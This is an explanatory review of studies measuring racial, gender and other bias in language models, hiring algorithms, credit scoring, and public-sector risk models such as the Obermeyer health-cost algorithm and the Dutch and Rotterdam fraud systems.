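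Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context to the hiring task. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. An employer that tested a model with only a bare résumé and a one-line prompt could therefore miss a large bias in the system it uses.

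The size and direction of the apparent bias can also depend on how a prompt signals a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used over 14.8 million prompts to compare different signals for the same group and found that their effects on the models' answers only partly overlapped.

### Mortgage applications and instructions to be unbiased

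In lending, the early evidence points more clearly to a disadvantage for Black applicants. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each by labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

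In one experiment with matched loan applications, a language model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were wider for applicants with poor credit. For a typical loan to a borrower with a score of 654, the difference in rates would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years. All eight models in the experiment, which dated from 2023 and 2024, recommended higher rates for Black applicants, though some showed no gap in approvals.

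Lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also replaced the race label with names. The gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.10 in interest rates. When they replaced the names with cities that had many or few Black residents, the gap in interest rates was 0.06 points and approvals had no clear gap.

They then returned to the version that stated race and added one sentence telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias. This eliminated the approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

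*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found such instructions much less reliable. The researchers tested four small models that anyone can download and run on 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. They made a second version of each application by replacing the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's own finances stayed the same, and the prompt never mentioned the applicant's race, though it gave the minority share of the neighbourhood's population.

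Llama-3.1-8B denied the original version 12.0 percentage points more often on average, and 20.6 points more often for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The average gap was 8.8 points for a Llama model adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Mistral. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama-3.1's gap to 5.6 points but slightly raised Qwen's. Telling them to act as fair-lending examiners raised Llama-3.1's gap to 14.1 points, and a general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

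The result may differ from Bowen and colleagues' because a model can more easily disregard a label marked "race" than a neighbourhood's characteristics. But the two studies also used different models, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the design of their prompts may have affected the results. The prompts had no credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood, and did not use the message format on which the models were trained.

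Mistral showed only a small gap in denials, but the reasons it gave differed. Among applications that it denied in both versions, it cited the uninformative reason "other" for 51.3% of the versions from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but for only 7.7% of the matched versions from white neighbourhoods. An applicant who receives that reason doesn't know what to fix or dispute. Instructions against bias made this disparity more common across the four models.

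The models' reasons did not simply repeat lenders' past decisions, although the models may have learned associations between race and wealth from other text. Earlier research found that lenders cite inadequate collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. Three of the four models cited it more often for minority neighbourhoods, even though the size of the loan relative to the property's value was the same. Most of the extra reasons the models gave were not ones the real lender had recorded for that applicant.

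All the models in these two studies are now old or small. Vohra and Ravikiran tested current models and found no clear racial gap in lending, but their ranking test was less sensitive for lending than for hiring, so it could have missed a small penalty.

### Differences that remain without names

In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as in names, titles and pronouns. A man might be described as "technical" and a "technical lead", while a woman with the same work history was "understanding" and a "people manager". To separate the effect of the wording from that of the names, the researchers also paired male names with the female wording and female names with the male wording in 300 résumés. The table shows the effect on estimated salary when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter.

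| Model | Male instead of female name, title and pronouns | Male-coded instead of female-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For three of these four models, wording mattered more than the name. If men and women describe similar careers differently, a model could assign them different pay even without their names. But some of the wording may be relevant to pay, since leading a technical team is a different job from managing people.

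Keita and colleagues also cite one study in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English, and another in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it included awards related to disability.

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, studied how candidates speak. They recorded job seekers in India and the UK answering interview questions, transcribed the answers and replaced names, cities and employers with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts from 1 to 5. Both models rated the Indian candidates less hireable. After the researchers adjusted for features such as sentence length and vocabulary range, the UK candidates still scored 0.44 points higher. But when the researchers gave 50 of the Indian transcripts names suggesting different sexes, castes and regions, the scores did not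 reliably change.

A test that only swapped names would not have found the gap between the Indian and UK participants. But the comparison between countries does not hold the applicant constant, as a name swap does. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The transcription software may also have made more errors with Indian accents. The gap could therefore reflect cultural bias, real differences between the answers, or both.

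### A screener that cannot tell candidates apart

A model can also pass a name-swap test because it judges applicants badly. In 2025, Webster tested the free versions of eight AI platforms with three fictitious résumés, for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention. Each résumé appeared under 18 names and without a name. The results differed between platforms. Mistral's Le Chat scored white men applying for the human resources job about 6 points out of 100 lower than the nameless résumé. A slower version of Google's Gemini marked down Black men for the same job by about the same amount, though this result was less certain. Grok 3 gave every applicant for that job the same score.

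Webster then submitted each nameless résumé for the two jobs it did not fit. For the human resources job, ChatGPT gave the human resources manager 83, the applicant with a background in call centres and banking 61, and the finance manager 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Across all jobs, whether a résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores and none of the variation in Grok's. An employer who tested Grok only by changing the names would have found no bias for the human resources job, but could not have used its scores to choose whom to interview.

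## Measurements of hiring and lending systems in use

Studies of hiring and lending systems in use rely on records of real applicants, who differ in qualifications, income and much else. Researchers can't hold these differences constant as they would in a correspondence experiment, so their choice of comparison matters. They can compare the system with equal treatment, for example selecting equally qualified men and women at the same rate, or with the recruiters or loan officers who would otherwise decide. A model that selects women at 70% of the rate for men falls short of equal treatment but improves on recruiters who select women at 60% of the rate for men.

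Putman and colleagues' review found that few studies compare these systems with human decision-makers. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) describes a debate between those who expect algorithms to replace biased recruiters and those who expect them to automate discrimination. The paper concluded that it was still unknown which kinds of algorithmic hiring, if any, are less biased than the alternatives.

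### Recruiters and an algorithm at a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. In 2023 the company added a model that recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy by comparing the job posting with the text of the CVs. Recruiters can look through this list before they search, or skip it. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025, for which recruiters made about 1.35 million contacts.

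For each month, they divided the rate at which recruiters contacted the women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. To measure the model alone, they assumed that Jobindex had contacted the people at the top of the list for each vacancy, in the same number as the recruiters actually contacted.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
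| Recruiters skipped the list and searched by hand | 0.813 |
| Top of the model's list, without a recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters looked at the list, then searched by hand | 0.854 |
| Contacts they took from the list | 0.791 |
| Contacts they found in the later search | 0.876 |

All of these ratios are below 1. The model alone did worse than the recruiters it might replace, and would fail the four-fifths rule. But the recruiters could affect the result twice, first by running a search and then by choosing from what it returned. Among the CVs they saw in manual searches, the ratio was 0.687, about the same as for the model's top candidates. The recruiters' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how they chose among those CVs. Jobindex hides names, photos and ages at this stage, so they weren't simply picking out women by name.

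The ratio compares all the women in the database with all the men, whether or not they are qualified for the jobs advertised. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, the ratio could fall below 1 without any bias. Kaya and Bogers repeated the calculation within each of 87 job categories and found women overrepresented among the contacts in only 13. The ratio was 0.49 in iron and metal work, and 0.73 even in childcare, where women supplied 64% of the CVs. So the mix of vacancies can't explain the whole gap, though men and women in the same category may still differ in experience.

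Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model together produce the most balanced contacts. The evidence for this is weaker, because recruiters chose when to open the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. Those vacancies may therefore have been different from the start. The ratio at the top of the model's list was 0.710 for them, compared with 0.699 for all vacancies. The advantage over manual search is also only 0.041. The paper reports it as a statistically significant difference of 0.063, but that figure matches the gap between manual search and the later searches alone. Assigning the list to vacancies at random would give a clearer answer.

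The model's training data may explain its lower ratio. Jobindex trained it on whether candidates responded positively after recruiters had chosen to contact them. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. They could not check whether it recommended the best people, because Jobindex does not know whom employers hired. But vacancies with more balanced contacts had, if anything, a slightly higher share of positive responses, so there was no sign that balance made the matches worse.

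### A model that tries less familiar candidates

For *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), Li, Raymond and Bergman obtained 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company from 2016 to 2019. Recruiters at the company reject 95% of applicants based on an online form, and the company hires about one in ten of those it interviews. Li and colleagues trained models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated which of the 39,947 later applicants each model would have selected for an interview, keeping the total number of interviews unchanged.

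One model was of the ordinary kind. It learned from 2,617 people who had been interviewed, and predicted an applicant's chance of being hired if the company granted an interview. The other model started from the same prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B measures how unusual an applicant's features are compared with those in the training data. The score is roughly the highest chance of being hired that is plausible given the data. Suppose a familiar type of applicant has a predicted chance of 15% and a B of 1 percentage point, while an unfamiliar type has a predicted chance of 10% and a B of 5 points. Their scores are about 17% and 20%, so the unfamiliar applicant gets the interview. The model then adds the result to its training data. B shrinks as more applicants of this type are interviewed, and their predicted chance falls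 if they do badly. This is a form of exploration, which lenders can also use to learn about unfamiliar applicants.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those interviewed | Women's share | Estimated share hired after the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models chose interviewees whom the company would hire at a higher rate than those the recruiters chose, and both chose more women. But the ordinary model cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic by more than half, while the model with the bonus more than doubled it.

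The results differ when judged by whether groups are selected at equal rates. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants. From the figures above, recruiters interviewed them at about 0.7 times the rate for everyone else, and the ordinary model would have selected them at about 0.3 times that rate. The model with the bonus would have selected them at about twice the rate for everyone else, which also fails the four-fifths rule, but in their favor.

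Part of that result came from giving the model each applicant's race, ethnicity and gender, which could be legally risky. When Li and colleagues removed this information, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, close to their share of applicants and still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Because most applicants were Asian, the original model had given a smaller bonus for that trait. Without the demographic information, many of the same applicants counted as unusual because of their education and work history.

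### Estimating what would have happened in interviews that never took place

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the models chose, a problem known as selective labels. Li and colleagues approached it in three ways, each with a different weakness.

The researchers began with applicants who had been interviewed. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters and compared its ranking of these applicants with the ordinary model's. Where the two disagreed about who belonged near the top, the company had hired 17 to 20% of the applicants the ordinary model ranked higher and only 5 to 8% of those the model imitating recruiters ranked higher. But recruiters might do their most useful work earlier, by rejecting hopeless applicants, whom this comparison leaves out.

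To cover all applicants, Li and colleagues let the people who were interviewed stand in for similar people who were not. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with certain features, each of those interviewed counts as 20 people. The estimate for a model is

share hired = (1/n) × Σ Y / p(X)

where n is the number of people the model would interview. The sum covers those whom recruiters also interviewed. Y is 1 if the company hired the person and 0 if not, and p(X) is the probability that recruiters interview someone with features X. This produced the 32% and 27% in the table.

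The method fails if recruiters noticed something important that is missing from the data. Here they had little opportunity to, since they never met applicants and saw mostly the same standardised information as the researchers. But they saw the name of an applicant's university, while the data included only broader facts such as its rank.

The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, which made it possible to test whether recruiters could spot hidden talent. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency granted interviews 50% more often than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not.

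Li and colleagues also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Among them, high scorers under either model were more likely to be hired than low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic under the model with the bonus, but less likely under the ordinary model. The company could have improved both its hiring rate and its diversity by following the model with the bonus only in borderline cases.

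The ordinary model was trained only on people recruiters had selected. Under Rambachan and Roth's theorem, this kind of training can reverse past prejudice, but there was no sign of that here. One likely reason is that the theorem requires decision-makers to use information missing from the files, and these recruiters apparently did not. Another is that the label was a human decision. If managers underrated Black candidates in interviews, all of the models would have learned from those judgements. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their result as an improvement by the company's own standards. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had job performance ratings, too few to train a model on actual performance.

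The simulation may also overstate how long exploration would benefit unfamiliar applicants. It could add outcomes to the training data only for applicants whom both the model and a recruiter had chosen. In real use, the company would interview everyone the model chose, so the uncertainty and the bonuses would shrink faster. If unfamiliar applicants then turned out to be weaker, their share of interviews would fall again.

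### Interest rates for borrowers of equal risk

Lending data don't show whether the applicants whom lenders refused would have repaid. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* by studying interest rates. They looked at US mortgages that lenders pass on to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take over the risk of default and set a price for it. Lenders have no credit-risk reason to charge different interest rates to borrowers with the same price for risk, so the researchers did not need to know who would have repaid.

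Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher mortgage interest rates than other borrowers of equal risk, especially in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. In a 2019 version of the paper, they put the difference at 0.079 percentage points for home purchase loans and 0.036 points for refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 0.079 points is about $237 in the first year. In a 2018 draft, they calculated that a gap of about this size equalled 14% of a lender's average profit on a loan. In the published version, they estimate the total cost to minority borrowers at over $450 million a year, down from $765 million in the 2019 version.

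The study also compared traditional lenders with fintech lenders, which rely on online applications and algorithms, and found that both overcharged minority borrowers. The gap in interest rates was similar for loans passed on to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. For loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, fintech lenders had smaller gaps on mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

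The evidence on approvals was more favourable to algorithms. In the 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in approvals by fintech lenders. A lender can therefore treat groups equally in approvals and still charge them different prices.

Bartlett and colleagues suggest that algorithms may charge more where lenders face less competition, or to borrowers they identify as less likely to compare offers. A pricing model could learn to do this from records of which offers borrowers accepted, without using race. It would then charge more to groups that have had fewer lenders to choose from, even if the records were accurate and no loan officer was prejudiced. This explanation is plausible, but a difference in rates does not prove it.

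Borrowers' own choices may account for some of the gap. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, English and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) cites research by Bhutta and Hizmo in which minority borrowers were less likely to pay "points", an upfront fee that lowers the interest rate. A borrower who pays no points will have a higher rate than one who does, even if the lender made both the same offer. Borrowers' choices also complicate the comparison between lenders, because people who apply to a fintech lender may differ from those who apply to a bank.

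### Flexible models that shift predicted risk

Many lenders already use statistical formulas, so machine learning may replace an older model rather than a loan officer. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines the effects of this change using data on US mortgages. It predicts default with traditional models and with machine learning, and compares how the predictions change for each racial and ethnic group.

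A better model separates borrowers whom the old model treated as alike, without changing the average predicted risk. Suppose an old model predicts a 10% default risk for each of 1,000 borrowers, 800 white and 200 Black. A new model predicts 5% for half of them and 15% for the other half. If the safer half includes 440 white borrowers and 60 Black borrowers, the new model lowers the predicted risk for 55% of white borrowers but only 30% of Black borrowers. The average predicted risk falls to 9.5% for white borrowers and rises to 12% for Black borrowers.

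Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. When they simulated a market in which lenders used machine learning predictions to set interest rates, the differences in rates grew both between groups and within them.

The paper distinguishes two possible causes. A flexible model might capture the relationship between a borrower's finances and default more accurately, for example by finding that a low income matters much more when the loan is large. This relationship could hold equally for borrowers of every race but affect more people in one group. Alternatively, the model might infer a borrower's race from a combination of other features and use it to predict default, which the researchers call triangulation. They attribute most of the change to flexibility. Removing proxy features would do little to reduce it, because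 the model would not depend mainly on inferring race.

It is harder to say whether the change is unfair. If the new predictions are right, some Black borrowers had previously paid less than their risk justified, and the larger gap reflects accurate records of unequal circumstances. But the data contain defaults only on mortgages that lenders had granted, so they can't show directly whether the new model would be equally accurate for applicants whom lenders had turned away.

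### Thin credit files

A credit score can also disadvantage a group by being less informative about its members. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined credit records for 50 million people in the US with data on their homes, mortgages and backgrounds. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default after a mortgage application. Its AUC was about 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and about 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

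One reason is that these applicants more often have thin files, with few loans or a short credit history. Blattner told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that someone with a single credit card and no mortgage gives a lender much less information. One missed payment from years ago may be a poor predictor of future repayment but can still lower the score substantially.

The effect is easiest to see in a simple version of the model that Blattner and Nelson use for lenders. The lender knows that a score is partly noise, so it doesn't take the score at face value. It estimates an applicant's creditworthiness as

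estimate = group average + w × (score − group average)

with

w = V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group and N is the variance of the noise. The noisier the score, the smaller w is, and the more the lender judges an applicant by the group average.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in measured creditworthiness is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. As an illustration, suppose two groups are equally creditworthy, and the variance of true creditworthiness and the variance of the majority's noise are both 1. A lender estimating an applicant's creditworthiness would then give the measurement a weight of 0.5 for the majority and 0.17 for the minority. If the lender approves anyone whose estimated creditworthiness is at least half a standard deviation above average, it approves 24% of the majority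 and 11% of the minority. An applicant whose true creditworthiness is one standard deviation above average has a 50% chance of approval in the majority and a 19% chance in the minority.

If the lender instead set its approval threshold half a standard deviation below average, the minority would have the higher approval rate, at 89% compared with 76%. Noise can therefore raise or lower a group's approval rate. It keeps good applicants from standing out, which hurts them most when lenders are strict.

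Blattner and Nelson found that better scoring models barely reduced the gap in accuracy between groups, even with machine learning and hundreds of features from each credit file. They trained a separate model for each group and also tried giving minority borrowers more weight in training. Differences in the files, such as the number and variety of loans, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default, and the researchers suggest that lenders' reporting practices and real differences in predictability may contribute to it.

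Blattner and Nelson used two independent methods to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. One was to look at the applicants' other debts. A person who was refused a mortgage may still have a car loan, and the credit file shows whether they fell behind on it. Default on other loans is a proxy for default on a mortgage, but the two were closely related among people who did get a mortgage.

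The other method relied on a 1977 law, the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators examine whether banks meet the credit needs of their local communities. Banks lend more just before an examination, so some people get a mortgage they would otherwise have been refused. Their repayments show how risky borderline applicants are. If a bank's information were worthless, these borrowers would default as often as its average borrower. The better the information, the more their default rate should exceed the average. This method gave an estimated loss of accuracy of 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income applicants, close to the earlier figures.

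Blattner and Nelson then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for everyone but real differences in default risk remained. The gaps in approval rates shrank by up to about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants corrected rejections of people to whom it would have made economic sense to lend. Other factors, including differences in risk, accounted for the rest of the gap.

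This noise can prolong the effects of past discrimination even when the records are accurate. People who are denied credit build up less credit history, so their scores are less precise, which gives banks less reason to approve their next application.

### Credit scores across the population

Bakker and colleagues linked credit files to census and tax data for more than 20 million people, which gave them each person's race and, for many, their parents' income. In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people.

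The credit scores understated the difference in repayment between Black and white borrowers. Among people with a score of 650, about 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of white borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a loan in the next four years. Recalibrating the scores separately for each race would widen the gap between Black and white borrowers' scores. Yet among borrowers who did not fall behind, Black borrowers had scores about 40 points lower than white borrowers. Among those who never made a late payment between 2000 and 2020, the gap in 2012 scores was still 15 points.

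The scores favour Black borrowers when judged by calibration but disfavour them when judged by the average score of people who repay. Kleinberg and colleagues proved this conflict between fairness measures, and it also divided the two sides in the COMPAS dispute. A lender that checks only calibration would miss the disadvantage to Black borrowers who repay.

Blattner and Nelson found no calibration bias among borderline home loans, but Bakker and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the whole population. Both findings may be right, because mortgage applicants are an unusual group. Bakker and colleagues agree with Blattner and Nelson that thin credit files cause lenders to confuse reliable minority borrowers with less reliable ones. They add that thin files may result from missed payments in early adulthood, which make it harder to get more credit.

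The study measures whether people fell behind on the credit they did have. Some may have fallen behind because lenders gave them worse terms, in which case earlier discrimination contributed to the recorded defaults. But worse terms can't be the whole explanation, because gaps also appeared among people whose only debts at age 20 were student loans with terms set by the federal government.

Differences in income and wealth explained little of the gap in repayment. Bakker and colleagues suggest the gap begins in childhood. Part of their evidence is that children who moved to areas with better repayment records became more likely to repay as adults. If they are right, much of the inequality in scores is historical bias that began before the borrowers had any credit record, and correcting lenders' labels would leave most of it in place.

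### When a model may discriminate less than people do

One argument for using models is that people often make these decisions poorly. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2021 study by Hangartner and colleagues in which recruiters on an online platform contacted people from immigrant and minority backgrounds 4 to 19% less often than other citizens. Li and colleagues cite another study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At the company Li and colleagues studied, recruiters' preferences among interviewed applicants were almost unrelated to who was eventually hired. When human judgement is this inaccurate, a model can choose stronger candidates and also treat groups more equally, without a trade-off between quality and diversity.

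Whether a hiring model widens or narrows the gap between groups depends heavily on how it handles applicants unlike those in its records. Li and colleagues' two models used the same company's files and started from the same predictions, yet one chose about six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants as the other. An employer that knows only that a model outperforms its recruiters therefore can't tell which effect the model will have. The employer also has to be willing to interview some people it is unsure about.

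A lender faces a harder version of this choice, because trying out an unfamiliar borrower costs more than an interview. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that better information about applicants could help where a better algorithm would not. But Bakker and colleagues cite Fuster and colleagues' work as evidence that using more information can also harm Black borrowers. The effect depends on what the information reveals. Evidence that someone with little credit history is a reliable borrower helps that person get a loan, while a finer measure of existing financial difficulties may raise the predicted risk of many others in the same group.

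The benefit also depends on what people do with the model's recommendations. Li and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and colleagues (2018) in which hiring outcomes were worse when managers made exceptions to an algorithm's suggestions. At Jobindex, however, recruiters' choices from the model's list were more balanced than the top of the list. Good recommendations can also make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, a pattern he called "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment in which Peng and colleagues balanced the list of candidates by gender before people chose from it. This reduced gender bias in some professions, but in others the bias remained because the people choosing had such strong preferences.

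## Audits of public-service and health-care systems

Researchers and journalists have had more access to some public-service and health-care models than to most hiring and lending systems. In a few cases, they obtained the model, its training data, or both.

### A health programme that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use models to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such models to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest of these models in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

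The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not the patient's race, to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the next. Health systems used the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. At the academic hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

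The researchers worked with the hospital and had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis. They had the model's inputs and scores, and knew its label. They also had medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They tested calibration by comparing Black and white patients with the same score, first on cost and then on health.

Black and white patients to whom the model gave the same score had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

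Both results follow from a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, so a model that predicts cost accurately must give Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Cost was therefore a poor proxy label for need, even though the cost records were accurate. Lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending, because every patient in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to appointments, and that distrust or doctors' prejudice may also reduce the care that Black patients receive.

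A demographic parity check would also have missed the problem. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the model selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for white patients. That was still too few, given how ill they were. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically to 46.5%.

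That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available when a model makes its predictions, so it measures the size of the disparity, not how much a better label would reduce it. To test labels, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data and compared the patients with the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

| Label | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found there | Black share of the top 3% |
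|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients without using a fairness constraint or giving the model patients' race. But the new model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

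Doctors' review did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then developed a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this label on stored data, and in 2019 a corrected product was still a goal.

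### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefits, as Dutch News reported in *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The government resigned over the affair in 2021. A learned model was only one part of the affair, which has become a standard example of a discriminatory algorithm.

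*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that this model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as a self-learning model with a few dozen indicators, which learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty concluded, according to Dutch News (2021), that this gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores. People decided to include citizenship as an input, although the model may have learned how much weight to give it.

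Officials also used nationality outside the model. According to BTW Media, the Dutch data protection authority found three practices unlawful and discriminatory: processing data on second nationalities, using nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and selecting cases by nationality. The last was a rule that people wrote and applied themselves. The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. An audit cited in the AI Incident Database found that officials had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance", and people on the blacklist got higher risk scores for childcare benefits, so officials' suspicions became input to the model.

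Even when a case had a high score, officials decided whether to accuse the parents and how much to reclaim, and the country's highest administrative court upheld rulings against parents. A later parliamentary inquiry found failures by the executive, the legislature and the judiciary after years of increasingly harsh fraud policy. It is unclear how many of the parents came under suspicion because of the model.

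The tax authority replied that it had deleted its dual-nationality data by mid-2020 and had already stopped using it in the risk model, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The regulator still fined the finance minister €2.75 million (GDPR Enforcement Tracker). In its annual report for 2023, the regulator wrote that "very little has changed" in government agencies' use of discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

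### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Each year, the city selected those with the highest scores for investigation, an average of 1,000 people. Some only had to send in documents, but inspectors visited others at home, where they reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model, tested it and published an account of its methods.

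The model predicted whether a person had broken the welfare rules, deliberately or not. It was trained on data about people the city had already investigated, using 315 features such as age, sex, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about a person and each built to correct the errors of those before it.

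The journalists got these materials after nearly two years of records requests and negotiation. The city released the source code and eventually the model, but withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each feature instead. The file with the charts turned out to contain the data, without names or anything to show who had broken the rules.

Without those outcomes, the journalists couldn't calculate error rates. They applied demographic parity, comparing how often people from different groups fell in the top 10% of scores. They also made copies of the records with one characteristic set to the same value for everyone, for example one copy in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, and ran both through the model. This shows how the model uses that one entry, but it is not a full test of counterfactual fairness.

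When every record was changed to show poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when every record showed good Dutch. It flagged 1.25 times as many when everyone was listed as a woman as when everyone was listed as a man. In the real records, parents were overrepresented among those flagged by a factor of almost 1.7, but listing everyone as the parent of one child gave a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap for parents therefore came from other features associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. When the journalists changed several characteristics together, a file describing a migrant mother was over five times as likely to be flagged as one describing a single Dutch man, though some of the profiles created this way would be unusual in real life.

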